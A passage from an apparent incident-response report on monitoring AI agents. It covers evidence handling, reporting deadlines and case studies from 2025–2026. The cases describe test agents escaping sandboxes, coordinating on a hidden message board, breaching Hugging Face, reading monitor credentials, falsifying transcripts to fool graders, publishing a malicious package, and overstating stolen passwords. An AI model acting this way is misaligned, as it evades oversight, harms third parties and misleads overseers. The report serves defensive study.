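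The 31-second figure comes from one security company's account of one attack, and it doesn't prove that no human was involved. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who stresses that a person directed the model and thinks this person was unskilled, because nobody kept the key needed to decrypt the data. Clark could not see the model's instructions and doesn't know where the attacker got the database password, so a person may have supplied it. The human's role matters for deciding whom to hold responsible, but a defender has to deal with the same 31 seconds either way.

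### Automatic response and wrongful shutdowns

No analyst can reliably act within 42 seconds, so some first steps have to be automatic. A wrong automatic response can do a lot of damage if it is too broad. At the rates assumed earlier, the insurer gets about ten false alerts a day and one real alert every eleven days.

| Automatic response, lasting ten minutes until an analyst decides | Working time lost per day | Working time lost per real alert |
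|---|---|---|
| Pause one handler's session | 1.7 hours | 18 hours |
| Shut down the service for all 500 handlers | 833 hours | About 9,200 hours |

Pausing one session is clearly justified if a theft would expose thousands of claimants. If alerts automatically shut down the whole service, false alarms would stop it for 100 minutes a day. A fraudster could also stop the insurer's work by emailing invoices that set off the alarm. Automatic steps should therefore be narrow and easy to reverse, and each should end after a set time unless an analyst extends it.

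The application should hold payments and deletions before they take effect, because a ten-minute pause afterwards doesn't undo them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to set approval points for higher-risk activities and to make sure they can halt an agent, review what it has done and reverse it where necessary. It issued this advice on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's models had accessed Hugging Face's systems during a test.

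### Letting a model help with triage

A language model can collect the trace, the sign-in records and the file list, arrange them in chronological order and suggest a cause. Megas and colleagues give triage their highest priority rating, 1, for AI-assisted defence. They also ask for human review and ask staff to report early when a model misclassifies an incident or exaggerates its effects.

Some measurements suggest that such help is useful. In a randomised trial that Microsoft reported in 2024, experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate when they used Security Copilot, its assistant for analysts. However, the trial used prepared tasks and a model that is now old, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the result.

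Letting a model close alerts is riskier. The second stage of Anthropic's detector for Claude Code removed most of the false alarms but dismissed about one in nine of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught. At the same rates, a model that closed the insurer's alerts would save analysts about 580 hours a year and dismiss roughly four of the 33 real alerts. Anthropic's sample was small, so the true number dismissed could be quite different.

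For the insurer, saving 580 hours, about a third of one analyst's working year, doesn't seem worth missing four attacks. The model could instead rank the alerts and prepare the evidence, leaving the analyst to close them. A much larger company might have to let the model close some alerts, in which case people should check a random sample of those it closes.

The Australian Signals Directorate says agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but its notice contains no measurements. It also warns organisations not to assume that agents will always behave as intended. This warning also applies to agents in the SOC, especially those that can revoke keys or disconnect computers.

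### Saving evidence before a restart

Restarting a hijacked agent can destroy the best evidence, but operations staff are tempted to do it immediately because it often returns the agent to normal. The agent's current conversation may exist only in the server's working memory, and the claims assistant deletes its temporary archive at 14:33:00. Freezing the agent's process before then preserves both the conversation and the archive.

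Megas and colleagues give only two of the 13 response outcomes their highest priority for securing AI systems. One is finding the root cause, and the other is collecting incident data and protecting its integrity. They point out that AI incidents involve unfamiliar kinds of data, such as the version of a training dataset and the settings used in training.

For the claims assistant, the team should save the items that disappear first before those that are already in storage:

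- a copy of the server's working memory, including running programs and open connections
- the full text last sent to the model, with the results of each tool call
- the agent's saved notes and temporary files
- the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and application, along with settings such as the one that controls randomness
- the invoice and any other document the agent retrieved, in the form it received them.

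The memory copy may contain passwords and claimants' details, so only a few people should have access to it. The fraudster might well face prosecution, so from the start the team should compute a hash of each piece of evidence and record everyone who handles it. NIST notes that formal chain-of-custody procedures, which keep such a record, may be unnecessary when nobody expects a prosecution.

If a provider hosts the model, the insurer can't copy the server's memory. The insurer should quickly send the provider the request identifiers and ask it to keep any related records, because routine deletion could otherwise remove them within 30 days.

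### Why a replay may show nothing

Investigators often rerun the request to see whether the agent repeats its behaviour. The test is worth doing, but a harmless result proves little, because the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

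If the hidden text hijacks the assistant in one run out of five, five replays have about a 33% chance of showing nothing wrong (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 20 replays, the chance falls to about 1%. The team must run the replays in a closed environment with invented claims, because a successful replay with the real tools would repeat the theft. Even if every replay is harmless, the original trace is still better evidence of what happened.

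### Recovering from poisoned memory or data

Recovery can be as simple as restoring a file or replacing a password. Megas and colleagues describe harder cases in which an organisation has to return to an older version of the software or retrain the model completely. They also advise testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning before using them.

Suppose the fraudster's invoice also made the assistant save a harmful note on 3 March, and the team finds the note on 20 March. If the insurer keeps nightly backups for 14 days, its oldest copy dates from 6 March and already contains the note. Restoring that copy would bring the attack back. If each note had its own version history, the team could delete the harmful one and keep the rest.

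Deleting that note may not be enough, because the assistant could have copied its instruction into other notes. The team should therefore find every session that read the note between 3 and 20 March and check the notes and drafts from those sessions. If this would take too long, the team can delete all notes written since 3 March, though handlers will then have to re-enter some preferences.

Poisoned training data takes more work to fix. The team removes the bad documents, returns to a model trained before they were added, and fine-tunes it again on the clean data. Further training of the poisoned model is less reliable, since it weakened the backdoor only slowly in the German-language experiment. If the provider trained the model, only the provider can take these steps.

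Some losses are permanent without a good backup. According to Clark, the JADEPUFFER attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and their history, and never stored or sent the key, so paying the ransom would not have restored the entries.

Before reconnecting the claims assistant, the team should repeat the invoice attack in a test environment and confirm that the fix works. The team can then let the assistant read single claims again, and restore bulk exports later. According to NIST, organisations used to finish most responses within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

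### Reporting duties

The law may require the insurer to report the theft before the investigation is complete. NIST gives no deadlines and warns that notification laws change often. These are the main laws that could apply to an AI service in the European Union, California or New York as of October 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | To the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless harm to people is unlikely. To the people affected "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high |
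| EU, Digital Operational Resilience Act | Most banks, insurers and other financial companies | Within 4 hours of classing an incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an update within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report a month after the latest update |
| EU, AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's supplier | 15 days for a serious incident, 10 for a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law |
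| EU, AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Without undue delay |
| California, data-breach law | Businesses that hold residents' data | To residents within 30 days of discovery. To the attorney general within 15 days after that notice, if it went to more than 500 residents |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
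| New York, financial cybersecurity rules | Insurers, banks and others licensed by the state's financial regulator | 72 hours after determining that a reportable incident occurred, and 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| New York, data-breach law | Businesses that hold residents' data | To residents within 30 days of discovery, with notice to state authorities |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours for a safety incident |

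The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems will have little practical effect until December 2027, when the postponed rules start to apply. After that, a company that uses such a system and discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier and then the authorities.

The laws on frontier models apply to the model's developer, so the insurer's duties come mainly from the data-breach and financial rules. These duties depend partly on what the files contained. California's law covers a bank account number only together with any code or password needed to use the account, but it also covers medical information, which a motor claim may include.

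Deadlines also start at different moments. GDPR's 72 hours start when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, which regulators take to mean when it is reasonably certain that the breach has affected personal data. If the analyst reaches that point at 15:00 on a Friday, the deadline is 15:00 on Monday. The insurer can send an incomplete report by then and add details later. The team should record when it reached each conclusion, because a regulator may ask. Contracts with the model provider and cloud host should also say how many hours each has to warn the insurer.

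Companies can also share information voluntarily. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, describes how AI developers, providers and users can exchange information about incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and each other. The insurer could share the invoice's hash, its hidden text and the fraudster's account name without revealing anything about its claimants. For step-by-step response procedures, CISA's general incident playbooks, which NIST recommends as examples, are more useful.

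## What did monitoring catch and miss in real incidents?

Public accounts of several AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 show roughly when the activity began, who noticed it and when the affected organisation found out. In most of these incidents, a developer's own agents went outside their tasks. In one, outsiders used a hosted model for espionage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran in isolated containers and were supposed to get software only through an internal package server. They used that server to leave messages for one another and, later, to reach the internet. An unreleased research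 model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest.

| When (UTC) | What happened | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Files on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team sees message-board use and forbidden internet access | Server and web-access logs |
| 27 June | A tool reports scanning inside the research network. On-call staff let the test continue | Network alert |
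| 5 July | After an outage, staff find an unauthorised account on the package server and take the server offline | Server accounts and settings |
| 8 July | A day after tests resume, agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | Folder names on the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first returns internal data to an agent | Hugging Face's security telemetry |
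| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder's access | The same telemetry |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | Public statement |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | Identity alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Stolen credentials |

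#### What OpenAI saw before the attack

OpenAI received two alerts before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The first, on 27 June, was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to find running services. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. They still advised that the test didn't need to stop.

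A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so it is easy to accept the test as the explanation. A similar explanation was right for most of the sessions that Snowflake reviewed. At OpenAI, the test explanation was true but incomplete, because the agents were scanning the company's research network. A rule based on where the agents were allowed to go would have separated this scanning from expected test activity more reliably than a rule based on what an attack looks like.

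The second alert followed an outage on the night of 4 July, which the agents caused by heavy use of the package server. This time the responders treated the evidence as a serious break-in. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported a software flaw to the company that makes the server. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

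Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If staff had paused the tests on 27 June until they understood the message board, they would have acted two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

#### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of an intrusion to a language model that sorts the company's security telemetry. The system flagged a combination of several signals, none of which revealed the intrusion on its own.

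Hugging Face cut off the intruder about two days after it got in. The attack took place mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that the delay was partly due to the time it took to reach someone. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Agents in a long test work through the weekend, so a team that responds more slowly then will be late fairly often.

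To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need 49 hours to read them once. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack in hours. It first tried commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Running the model there also kept stolen passwords out of other companies' logs. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

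Some of the recovered actions came from an outside machine that the agents had taken over before they reached Hugging Face. Dubach notes on a personal blog that the first recovered action dates from 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face could not have detected the activity in its own logs during those two days, because it took place on someone else's computer.

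The agents did limited damage compared with the access they obtained. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a finding that the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A detector that looks for destruction, such as mass deletion or encryption, might have missed an intruder like this.

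#### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

An alert about OpenAI's own cloud systems led the company to discover its connection to the Hugging Face attack. On 19 July, six days after that attack had ended, a monitoring tool detected unusual identity requests while agents were attacking OpenAI's systems. While tracing the requests, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the call about the credentials as the moment when OpenAI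 realised the two incidents were one.

Each company therefore had half the evidence. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

After the alert fired, staff also took five and a half hours to begin halting the tests. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials to disable the tool.

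In July, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*) that OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't name any. OpenAI's technical report later confirmed that order of events. One unnamed Reuters source also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. This is a more serious claim, and it rests on that source alone.

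### What the agents' own records contained

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

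Much of this was written in plain language. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents assigned each other jobs, reported results and discussed how to fool the program that scored the test. A person who read even a few of these records would have seen that agents that were supposed to be isolated were cooperating.

OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on the company's internal coding agents, so the research tests received less attention. OpenAI now says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. The claim is believable because the messages were so explicit and began almost three days earlier. However, the test used a known incident, the testers knew what to look for, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate. That rate matters because these experiments launched tens of thousands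 of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues.

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the transcripts to check how they had solved each task, so they looked for ways to make one command appear there while another ran. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 90 of them (about 7%).

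OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. That seems inconsistent with the 7%, unless the two findings refer to different records. A record of system calls would show which commands actually ran.

The outside investigators and OpenAI also disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were searching for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The second explanation is more useful for monitoring. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An operator could therefore watch agents more closely when every earlier attempt at their task has failed.

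The independent investigation also had limits. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. A small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the alerts, so the account of those decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

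### Other cases in which developers' agents got out

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. At the time, agents were also using OpenAI's package server to exchange messages. OpenAI learned of the file access in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

The portal's log could probably have shown requests from an unfamiliar address, but not that an AI agent sent them or which company was running it. OpenAI was better placed to make that connection, but six to ten weeks passed before it did. At least another ten days passed before the government heard. The second delay is easier to shorten because it doesn't depend on any detector.

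Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, with activity going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and the package ran on 15 systems.

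The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest activity. A misconfigured test is hard to monitor because staff who believe it has no route to the outside have little reason to look for outbound connections. An alert for any successful outbound connection from such a test would need no baseline, since the expected number is zero.

In the most recent case, on Sunday 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on name-server lookups and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. This time OpenAI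 disclosed the incident within five days, but it was under far more scrutiny by then than in June.

### A provider that noticed outside attackers

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attackers who were Anthropic customers. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

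Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November. The report doesn't give a start date for the operation, so readers can't work out how long the attackers had been active before Anthropic noticed.

The attackers presented their work as legitimate security testing, but Anthropic says their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At the peak, they sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

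The provider's records included some exaggerated claims by Claude, such as having obtained passwords that didn't work, so only the victims' logs could confirm a theft.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing network addresses, file hashes or similar details that other organisations could search for. Without these, an organisation that Anthropic hadn't identified as a target had no simple way to check its own records for signs of the attack.

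### Comparing the cases

In the table, delays run from the first known activity against the affected organisation.

| Case | First detector | Layer of the first signal | Delay to detection | Delay to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Victim | Several layers, combined | About 2 days | 9 days until OpenAI said its agents were involved |
| Medicare portal | Unclear; OpenAI learned of it in August | Unclear | 6 to 10 weeks for OpenAI | 12 weeks |
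| Anthropic's three organisations | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed it | Unclear | Up to about 4 months | Unclear; public on 30 July |
| OpenAI training run | Developer | Unclear; the agent got past a network filter | 5 days at most | Unclear; public by 25 September |
| GTG-1002 | Developer, as model provider | Application: requests to the model | Unclear | During the 10-day investigation for known victims |

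In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first relevant alert came on 27 June, before the victim had anything to detect. A table with one row for the attack does not show that OpenAI had this earlier knowledge.

These delays had different causes, which need different remedies. Some records didn't exist or lacked an important field. For example, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the package server, so it couldn't identify which agent had acted. Better logging would help with these gaps. Hugging Face, however, couldn't see OpenAI's network or the machine the agents used as a base, and solving that problem requires companies to exchange evidence.

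Other records existed but nobody read them in time. The message board was on OpenAI's own server for weeks. During the attack, a security vendor's software automatically catalogued 544 files in two public repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen data, according to the vendor's sponsored article for SC Media. The files covered more than eight hours of the operation, some of it command by command. An analyst who opened them that evening could have seen an attack in progress.

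The remaining failures came after someone had noticed a problem. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in May, and responders understood the message board's basic function on 27 June and found the unauthorised account on 5 July. In this case, the best documented, stopping the tests would probably have made more difference than adding sensors. The stolen Drift tokens were a different kind of failure because the customers' logs contained few signs that anyone could have been expected to act on.

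### What the companies changed

OpenAI published a list of changes in August. Several correspond closely to what had gone wrong.

| Change at OpenAI | Earlier problem |
|---|---|
| Software reads models' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and eventually wherever a model has tools | This monitoring had focused on internal coding |
| Staff should receive a notice within 30 minutes, and a call at any hour for the most severe alerts | Warnings didn't lead to a prompt shutdown |
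| Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false | On 27 June they let the test continue |
| All research environments record identity, network and cloud-management activity, with more sensors on individual machines | Coverage differed between environments |
| Decoys and automatic probes check whether controls work | Agents found gaps before staff did |
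| One tool will stop every run of a given test or type of agent | Staff had to stop tests and disable access in stages |
| Written severity levels will define who must be told and who may stop a test | Leaders didn't grasp what the message board meant |

The rule on pausing is probably the most important of these. Applied to the identity alert of 19 July, it would have stopped the agents by about 13:03, allowing half an hour each for the notice and the investigation. That is before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

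It might not have worked on 27 June. The responders that day had an explanation for the alert, and a tired colleague could record "known security test" as a false alarm. The new severity levels are meant to prevent this by listing attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents as reasons to escalate. They will succeed only if responders escalate such behaviour even when it happens during a known test.

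A tool for stopping every run also needs a complete list of what is running. On 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family. Six days later they found another version still in use.

In the training run of 20 September, an agent could still reach an outside service after these changes had begun. OpenAI noticed and stopped the run, which is an improvement on June, but one case isn't enough to estimate what share of escapes the new monitoring catches.

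After GTG-1002, Anthropic changed how it monitors customers. It improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began developing earlier warnings for attacks that run largely by themselves. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced ten months later, applies a lesson from that incident by searching across many requests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's own models broke into other organisations, the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Those steps reduced the immediate danger, but they don't show whether Anthropic's monitors would find the next such case sooner.

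### Which incidents never appear

This comparison includes only incidents that were discovered and disclosed, which distorts it in two directions. An intrusion that began in June and takes six months to find won't appear until December, so the delays seen so far are probably shorter than the true average. But a company that stops an agent within a minute may see nothing worth publishing, so monitoring's quickest successes may be missing.

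Disclosure by one company can also prompt others to look. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both reported real break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so the cluster of cases in the summer of 2026 may reflect more searching as well as more incidents. Incidents at smaller organisations with few records and no duty to publish are probably missing from the public record. Attacks that succeed undetected are missing too, and EchoLeak is public only because researchers found the flaw and reported it.

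Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who decide which logs to release and how to describe their own mistakes. The Hugging Face attack is better documented because Hugging Face, the victim, published first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's announcement came five days later and predicts that the incident will raise questions about disclosure standards. If Hugging Face hadn't detected the attack, the public would have depended on OpenAI to discover and report it.

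METR has called for independent investigations that also examine root causes and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Prosecutors may obtain some of the missing records first. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.
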